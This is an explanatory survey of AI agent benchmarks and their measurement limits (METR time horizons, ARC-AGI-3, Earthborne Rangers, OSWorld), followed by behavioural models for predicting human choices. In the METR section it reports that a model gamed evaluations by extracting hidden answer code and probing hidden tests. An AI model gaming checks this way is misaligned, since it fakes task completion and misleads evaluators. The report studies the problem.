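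Even safe trials may be too slow. A delivery company with 20 vans that gets one result per van per day collects about 7,300 a year, fewer than the 8,192 combinations of a lock with 13 two-way choices. It would have to start from its dispatchers' experience or a good simulator and use real trials to make corrections.

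## How far AI agents have got in long and unfamiliar tasks

After a company deploys a language model, the model's weights normally stay fixed. Its performance on long tasks then depends on its training and the software around it.

### The loop around the model

A language model works as an agent when a program called a harness, or scaffold, runs it in a loop. Suppose a delivery company asks an agent why tomorrow's schedule sends two vans to the same street. The harness gives the model the question and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command. The model outputs a request to open the schedule. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the text so far, and runs the model again. The model might then search the orders, cancel a duplicate booking and rerun the scheduling program to check the result. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on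 steps.

From one step to the next, the model keeps only the text that the harness sends back. This text has to fit in the context window, the most a model can process at once. When a long job overflows the window, the harness can delete the oldest entries (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also let the model keep notes in a file. Each of these methods can lose important information. If a summary omits that the agent has already cancelled one of two bookings, the agent may cancel the other too.

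### How small errors add up

If any mistake ruins a job, and mistakes are independent and never repaired, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It has an even chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would extend that to about 690 steps.

Repairing mistakes helps just as much. If the agent finds and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents can now do longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

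A mistake is much easier to repair when it shows up at once, as when a software test fails. A wrong assumption about what the customer wanted can spoil every later step without producing an error message. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that AI systems are often confidently wrong, which makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

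### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures how long a task they can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This length is in human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

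In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
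| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

The upward trend is clear, but the figures depend on which tasks METR includes. When it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of these and estimated the rest.

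A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80%. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, about a third of the 50% one. The actual gap is larger because tasks that take people the same time differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company may therefore be able to find some two-hour jobs that an agent does reliably.

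METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Cheating has made the latest figures even less certain. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

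If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it may understate what the model could do if it attempted the tasks properly.

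Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including computer use and self-driving, but the horizons differed considerably between areas.

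### Unknown games

Unlike METR's tasks, ARC-AGI-3 comes without instructions. It consists of 135 hand-designed, turn-based games made for ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the player's number of actions with a typical person's, so an agent that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

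When ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

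ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort, so memory made more difference than reasoning effort. OpenAI had found a smaller effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction.

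Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement that better memory software cannot explain. The 99.9% Provider Adapter result may be more relevant to a company deciding whether to use Astra, because customers can use the same memory features.

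At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves.

Earlier models often noticed useful details but could not act on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps that one control rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the old arcade game *Breakout* and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

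Completing a level could also reinforce a model's mistake about how a game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but the model kept applying the same theory and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, while GPT-5.5 generated more possibilities but had trouble settling on one.

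Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness. OpenAI later found that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

Astra's result shows that current agents can work out at least some unfamiliar rules very efficiently. But the games always respond in the same way to the same action, and their goals are fixed. ARC Prize says the score does not prove that Astra has general intelligence. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder suggests that specially labelled data and reinforcement learning could account for Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic has not explained. If so, the model may have seen that type of puzzle in training, even though each game is new to it.

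### Practice and exploration in a card game

Epoch AI's test based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers* gives agents more chance to learn from practice. The player builds a deck and explores a wilderness, with up to 21 objectives to complete. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. An agent usually plays the opening section ten times. Only the last two attempts count, so it can use the first eight to experiment and take notes.

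Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that agents did not improve even over 30 attempts. An expert human completed 20 objectives, far more than any model. The agents were especially poor at avoiding fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when none are left. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5.

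The models also experimented too little. There are at least 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, but each model used its most-used type in 50% to 100% of its practice attempts.

Two older experiments found similar behaviour in much simpler problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave models a few buttons with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and another 40%, and an agent tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average. There is a 16% chance that the better button fails on its first trial while the other pays, and the agent never tries the better one again. It can also get stuck on the worse button after a tie, for example if both fail at first and the worse one pays next. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when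 it reasoned step by step and received a summary of past results instead of the raw history.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that small Gemma 2 models often described a good strategy but still chose the option with the best results so far. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more. These models are now old, but the July card-game results suggest that much stronger models still had the same problem in a more complicated setting.

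Epoch's conclusion that agents did not learn from practice was out of date by September. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the test's designers. Epoch then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the travel and fatigue that the test was meant to measure. The ban is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether agents learn a range of skills, though it is debatable because the best human player had used the card too, and discovering a strong strategy is part of learning a game.

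Epoch AI also recruited 15 people for testing over the summer, two of whom dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best player.

To measure learning separately from initial skill, Epoch compares an agent's score after eight practice attempts with its score without practice. In July, the difference was roughly zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. So agents can now learn from experience in this game, though Epoch's test may understate how much. Outside auditors found that agents often left contradictions in their notes, and suggested requiring agents to reorganise them regularly. Epoch declined because it regards good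 note-keeping as part of the skill.

Leading models have also improved at *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which one bad choice can ruin a long run. They now win more than 90% of runs on the easiest setting, but at most 20% on the hardest.

### Office work and housework

OSWorld tests whether agents can do ordinary jobs in computer applications. By August 2026, the best system on a checked version of the original test completed 90.2% of the tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

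*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced much longer tasks, in which agents have to carry information between applications and produce a finished piece of work. According to Epoch AI, there are 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. When the test appeared in June, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, although its average score was 54.8% when partial work earned credit. Compounding errors can produce a gap like this. If a task has ten checks and an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten about 35% of the time.

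Scores for partial work have risen since. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5. These scores are not comparable with the 20.6% for completed tasks, and they may not be fully comparable with one another. Astra's figure covers a subset of tasks that run offline, while Opus 5's is an average over five runs, according to Steel.dev, which keeps a similar list. The companies reported both figures themselves.

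OpenAI says that Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation that included delays, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most commonly cited figure for physical work comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, but 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full.

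BEHAVIOR-1K, like RLBench, is a simulation, so the phrase "real household tasks" is misleading. Its activities only resemble real housework. The gap between 12% on BEHAVIOR-1K and 89% on RLBench therefore can't show how much harder the real world is for robots than a simulator. It is more likely due to the length of the tasks. RLBench includes many short actions, while tidying a room means finding, grasping and moving many objects, and one mistake, such as dropping a plate, can ruin the result.

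Physical homes add slippery floors, unfamiliar furniture and pets, so success there could well be lower. Industrial robots are not good evidence either way because, as Epoch AI points out, most of them follow a script or a human operator and don't have to decide what to do next.

### Learning on the job

METR's human completion times come from people who are new to the work. An experienced dispatcher does better than a new recruit partly because she has learned which customers never answer the door and which drivers dislike motorways. An agent with fixed weights starts each job like a new recruit unless the software that runs it supplies notes from earlier jobs.

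Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AI able to do most mental work would need continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its release. AISI adds that larger context windows, or better use of them, could also help.

Notes are the simpler method because a manager can read, correct or delete them without changing the model. The October card-game results show that good notes can improve later performance. But an agent has to choose what to record, find the right note at the right time and revise it when circumstances change. For example, a note that a customer is never home before six becomes misleading if the customer starts working from home.

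Changing a model's weights could let it retain skills that are hard to write down. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material about a new passage, which they used to update its weights. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without having the text in front of it, compared with 33.5% when they trained it on the passage alone. But as the model learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

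Updates of this kind would also make an agent harder to check. A company might test an agent thoroughly in June and be using a noticeably different one by August. It would have to either repeat its tests after each update or accept changes that nobody had examined.

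## Predicting human choices, alone and in games

Even when an agent plans deliveries well, the result depends partly on what customers do, which may differ from what they should do. Suppose the delivery company offers to insure a £100 parcel for £2, and one parcel in 100 goes missing. The insurance costs twice the average loss of £1, so a financial adviser would tell most customers to decline it. The company wants to know how many will buy it anyway, and a behaviour model can predict this correctly even if every buyer is making a mistake.

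### Expected utility, prospect theory and the logit rule

Economists' standard account of good choices is expected utility theory, and they long used it to predict choices too. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome, meaning how much the person values it, by its probability, and adds up the results:

V = Σ p × u(x)

Here x is an outcome, p is its probability and u(x) is its utility. If each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, so it can be worth paying more for insurance than the average loss. But this effect is tiny for small sums. Someone with £20,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would pay only about a quarter of a penny more than £1 to insure the parcel.

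The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe what people actually do. It replaces both parts of the formula:

V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

In this version, x is a gain or loss relative to a reference point, usually what the person has now. The function v gives losses more weight than equal gains, and π overweights small probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of a loss counts as about 4%, and a customer would pay up to about £2.55 to insure the parcel. Losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, so the same customer would refuse a coin toss to win £100 or lose £60.

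Neither formula allows for inconsistency, but people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. The logit choice rule turns values into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(λV(A)) / (e^(λV(A)) + e^(λV(B)))

This is the softmax formula with an added number, λ, for how sensitive the person is to differences in value. If A has a utility of 3, B has a utility of 2 and λ is 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time. If B's utility were 2.9, they would choose A only 52% of the time, so people make small mistakes more often than large ones. With the original utilities, they would choose A about 99% of the time if λ were 5, and at random if λ were 0.

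### Ten thousand choices between gambles

Until recently, researchers tested theories like these on a few dozen or a few hundred problems. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. Each problem offered two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities.

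The team then used neural networks to find the best version of each theory. For expected utility, a network could learn any utility curve, but the model had to multiply each utility by its probability and add the results. The least restricted network received both gambles and could combine the numbers in any way. The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble most people preferred, on problems not used to train it.

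| Model | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility, with a learned utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The differences look small partly because this measure ignores the size of the majority. A model that predicts a 51% majority when the true figure is 95% is scored as fully correct. On squared error, which penalizes such errors, the largest improvement came from letting one gamble affect how people value the other. The mixture of theories does this in an interpretable way, by switching between two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities depending on the problem.

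Theories written by researchers predicted human choices better than the neural networks did when data were as limited as in earlier studies. The networks became more accurate than the theories only as the number of problems grew.

### Adding theory to machine learning

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reported an open competition that addressed the same question with less data. The data covered 694,500 decisions by 926 people on 270 problems. Teams could train their models on 210 of the problems and had to predict choices in the other 60, whose results the organisers withheld until after the deadline.

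The winning entry built on a psychological model called BEAST. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes BEAST as a simulation of 4,000 people. Each simulated person adds up the difference between the gambles' average payoffs, the difference between a few imagined outcomes of each, and some random noise. Suppose one gamble pays £3 for certain and the other has a 10% chance of paying £32. The risky gamble pays slightly more on average, but someone who imagines five of its outcomes has a 59% chance of imagining no win, and will probably take the £3.

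The winners gave BEAST's prediction, along with measures of the psychological tendencies behind it, to a gradient boosting program, which builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th. An entry that used no machine learning came second, and its predictions were not significantly worse than the winners'. When there were only 210 problems to learn from, theory evidently mattered more than the learning method.

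Later versions of the paper call the winning model BEAST-GB and measure its completeness, which is the share of predictable variation it captures:

completeness = (error of random guessing − model's error) / (error of random guessing − unavoidable error)

The errors are mean squared errors. Some error is unavoidable because each experiment includes a limited number of people. If 60% of a population would choose gamble A, the share in a sample of 100 people will typically be about 5 points too high or too low, and no model can predict which.

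| Data | BEAST alone | BEAST-GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition problems | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Peterson's problems | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| Fifteen other experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

BEAST did badly on the 15 other experiments because it gave too much weight to average payoffs. It still ranked the problems in roughly the right order, so the boosting program could correct the bias. But the best version of prospect theory reached 93.8% on the same data, only one point below BEAST-GB. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* gives prospect theory's long dominance as a possible case of a field keeping familiar assumptions when others would predict better. These results complicate that argument, because BEAST's assumptions predicted better than prospect theory's in the competitions but much worse in these experiments.

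The strongest evidence for BEAST-GB comes from tests on experiments excluded from its training data. When Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and tested it on the remaining one, its completeness averaged 85.3%. For problems that appeared in several experiments, its error was 10% lower than that from assuming people would choose as they had in the other experiments. This is possible because each experiment's results include sampling error, which a model fitted to thousands of choices partly averages out.

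These figures all describe groups. When Peterson and colleagues fitted their mixture of theories to individuals, its predictions of new decisions were typically wrong by about 24 percentage points, and prospect theory did slightly worse. The problems also stated every payoff and nearly always the probabilities. Neither a customer deciding whether to wait in for a parcel nor the company has such a list.

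### Guessing what other people will guess

People's choices are harder to predict when each person is also trying to predict the others. In one well-known contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Even if everyone picked 100, the target would be 66.7, so no one has a reason to pick more than that. If everyone realises this, no one has a reason to pick more than 44.4, and repeating the reasoning leads to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0.

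CAIDA's director, Kevin Leyton-Brown, uses the contest in his 2016 talk *Modeling Human Play in Games* because its equilibrium is one of the strongest predictions game theory makes. But when Rosemarie Nagel ran the contest in the 1990s, the average first guess was about 37, so the target was about 24 and a player who followed the equilibrium would have lost. Advising a player well therefore depends on predicting what other people will do, including their mistakes.

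Level-k models explain the guesses by limiting people to a few steps of reasoning. Players at level 0 pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, she expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7.

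Quantal response models assume instead that people make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more by them. The models apply the logit rule to each action's expected payoff. In the delivery company's price game, if the rival is equally likely to charge £5 or £4 a parcel, cutting to £4 earns £450 a day on average and staying at £5 earns £425. With a sensitivity of 0.01 per pound, the company cuts 56% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each firm responds this way to how often the other actually cuts, and both cut about 55% of the time.

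### Which models predict play best

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared five behavioural models on 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies, covering 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games and tested it on the rest.

Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82% of the games, some people took actions that have zero probability in every equilibrium. To allow for these actions, Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that people sometimes choose at random instead, and in the best fit, random choice accounted for well over half of the prediction.

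The best of the five models was quantal level-k, which assumes that people reason to a limited depth and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The fitted model implied that about 32% of players were at level 0, although many earlier studies had assumed that almost none were. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a version of the cognitive hierarchy model that predicted slightly better with two parameters instead of five.

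The follow-up *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that any such model must assume something about what level-0 players do. If level-0 players in the guessing contest averaged 60 instead of 50, the level-1 guess would rise to 40 and the level-2 guess to 26.7.

*Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that a neural network without this expert knowledge significantly outperformed the previous best model, which relied on features designed by experts. Each unit in the network holds a table of numbers instead of a single number, so the same network can handle games with different numbers of actions.

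The largest test so far, reported in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), covers 93,460 decisions in 2,416 generated games. Each game has two players, each with two options. The 4,673 participants each played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end.

Zhu and colleagues also report completeness, but they define 100% as the performance of their own unrestricted network. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a model with level-1 reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion scored 82%. Letting a neural network adjust the depth of reasoning, the noise in people's choices and their beliefs about others' noise for each game raised the score to 97%. Most of the improvement came from letting the noise vary. People chose more erratically in games that took more steps of reasoning or had very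 unequal payoffs, and more consistently when one equilibrium was best for both players.

A score of 100% on this scale probably leaves little unexplained, though it could leave a lot. About 39 people played each game, so sampling alone would produce a mean squared error of roughly 0.004. The network's error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0875 for random guessing. Its completeness, as Plonsky and colleagues define it, would be around 96%.

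Little predictable variation remains to be explained in people's average first choices in simple games and gambles. If human behaviour is still an open problem, the difficulty must lie elsewhere, for example in predicting individuals or how people behave in long relationships. The delivery company and its rival can learn from each other's prices every day, but Zhu's participants had no chance to learn from each other's choices.

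### Separating aims from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot show both what people want and what mistakes they make. This suggests that better data and larger networks cannot remove all the difficulties.

The logit example shows why. Someone who chooses A 73% of the time may have utilities of 3 for A and 2 for B, and a sensitivity of 1. But she would choose the same way if her utilities were 2 for A and 3 for B and her sensitivity were −1, meaning that she tends to choose what she likes less. Or she might have no preference, only a habit of choosing A 73% of the time. Observing more choices doesn't help, because reversing all her utilities along with her sensitivity always gives the same predictions.

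Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the absurd explanations, because they are about as simple as the sensible one. Here, the reversed version differs from the sensible one only by a few signs. An accurate account of someone's aims and biases may even be more complicated than one that says she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does.

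This argument is sound, but it limits advice more than prediction. All three explanations lead to the same forecast, so a company that only wants to know how often she will choose A doesn't need to decide between them. An assistant choosing on her behalf does need to, because it would serve her badly if it gave her A when she preferred B.

The choice of explanation can affect a forecast when circumstances change. Suppose few customers buy the parcel insurance, either because they don't want it or because they haven't noticed the box on the order page. Both explanations fit the existing records, but they lead to different forecasts if the company makes the box larger. The company can test these forecasts by showing the larger box to a random half of its customers.

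However, no experiment on choices could rule out the reversed utilities. Ruling them out requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to aims, for instance that people who say they regret a purchase usually mean it. Most people would accept this assumption, but it is a judgement about people that doesn't come from their choices.

### When people respond to the model

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a different objection, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that patterns in past behaviour may no longer hold when a government changes its policy, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do.

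The same can happen to a delivery company. Suppose 85% of customers are at home for their booked slot, partly because a missed delivery means a trip to the depot. If the company introduces free evening redelivery, missing a delivery will be less inconvenient, so more customers will go out, but a model fitted to the old records would still predict that 85% will be at home.

The usual remedy is to model the preferences behind the behaviour, since these should stay the same when the policy changes. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that past behaviour may not reveal those preferences, so the second objection weakens the remedy for the first. The company could still offer evening redelivery in a few randomly chosen towns and measure how many people are out, without knowing everything its customers want. Such a trial is easy for a parcel company to run, but a central bank often can't run one.

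Publishing a prediction can also change behaviour. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem in 2020 as performative prediction. A prediction is performatively stable if it remains the best one for the data that result from acting on it. The best-known real example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices, which, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

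Suppose the company publishes a forecast of the queue at its depot, and more customers stay away the longer the forecast is. If the forecast is q minutes, the actual queue is 30 − 0.5q minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a queue of 15. If the company then forecasts 15, the queue is 22.5, and if it forecasts 22.5, the queue is 18.75. If it keeps using the latest queue as its next forecast, the forecasts settle at 20 minutes, which produces a queue of 20 minutes.

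If customers react more strongly, so that the queue is 50 − 1.5q, a forecast of 20 is still correct, but the company won't find it by using each result as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 22, it would get queues of 17, 24.5 and 13.25, each further from 20 than the last. Repeated updating works in this example only if an extra minute in the forecast changes the queue by less than a minute.

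The company could instead estimate how people react to its forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats each published prediction as an intervention with its own effect on the outcome. The company can estimate that effect from past forecasts if they varied for reasons unrelated to the queue, so it might add small random changes to future forecasts.

Reactions to a forecast therefore don't make prediction impossible. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can come true even if voters respond to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. When reactions are sudden, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if the queue is 30 minutes whenever the forecast is 20 minutes or less, and 10 minutes otherwise, every forecast is wrong. The company could alternate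 between forecasts of 20 and 21 minutes, and the queues would average 20 minutes, but each forecast would still be wrong by about 10 minutes.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can influence social outcomes and still be statistically reliable, but that reliable predictions may be bad ones. Suppose the company texts only the customers it expects to be in, and the text persuades people to stay at home. If it forecasts a 90% chance that customers will be in and texts them, 90% are in. If it forecasts 50% and sends nothing, 50% are in. Both forecasts match what happens, so checking the records would reveal no error in either, but a company that kept forecasting 50% would waste half its trips.

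## Language models as stand-ins for people

BEAST and the models of strategic play need problems stated as payoffs and probabilities. A delivery company may instead want to know how customers would react to a new apology message or a parcel locker at the petrol station. Language models can take questions like these in ordinary words, so researchers have started to use them as substitutes for human participants.

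Researchers use two main methods, fine-tuning and prompting, to make a language model respond as a person would. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on records of what people chose. Researchers write each record as a transcript and train the model to reduce the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the participant's response. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher starts the prompt with a description of a person, such as "a 35-year-old nurse from Leeds", or the transcript of an interview with her, then asks the model to answer a question as she would.

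### Centaur

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then each trial, such as which of two slot machines the participant picked and what it paid. They started from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, kept those weights fixed, and trained extra ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one processor.

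The team held back a tenth of the participants and some whole experiments for testing. One experiment presented a familiar task as a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options, while the most similar training task offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. The table converts the published average losses into the typical probability that each model gave to the participant's actual response.

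| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialist psychological model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story (magic carpets) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The specialist models included prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than they did in all but one experiment, but the comparison put the specialist models at some disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, whereas here each model used one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's weights were also the same for everyone, but it could infer a participant's habits from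 the earlier choices in the transcript.

### Predicting one choice or a whole session

Centaur's scores measure how well it predicts a person's next choice, given all of that person's real choices so far. A company testing an idea on simulated customers has no real choices to supply, so the model has to generate the whole sequence, using its own earlier answers as input in place of a person's.

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still fail to simulate her behaviour. Suppose someone chooses between two machines 100 times. The left one pays more often at first, but after 50 trials the right one does, and she switches at trial 55. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. If the rule plays the game on its own, however, it never switches, so it misses the behaviour the experiment was designed to show. The rule predicts well because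 it is given her actual previous choice at each trial, including after she switches, but in a simulation it can only repeat its own.

Namazova and colleagues ran this experiment with Centaur. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted to the change only weakly. In some runs it stuck to one machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama adapted more convincingly. The team judged these results against a simple learning model rather than against people, but used human data for two other tests. In one, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. In the other, a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

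Binz's team had run their own simulations of the exploration task and reached the opposite conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Namazova's team tracked how often the model chose the better machine as the turns ran out, and a model can earn a similar total to people while making different choices along the way. Anyone planning to use Centaur in place of participants should therefore check that it reproduces the specific effect they want to study.

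### Whether Centaur uses the task

Other critics asked whether Centaur bases its predictions on the task or on patterns in people's choices that have little to do with it, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialist models even without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed people's earlier choices.

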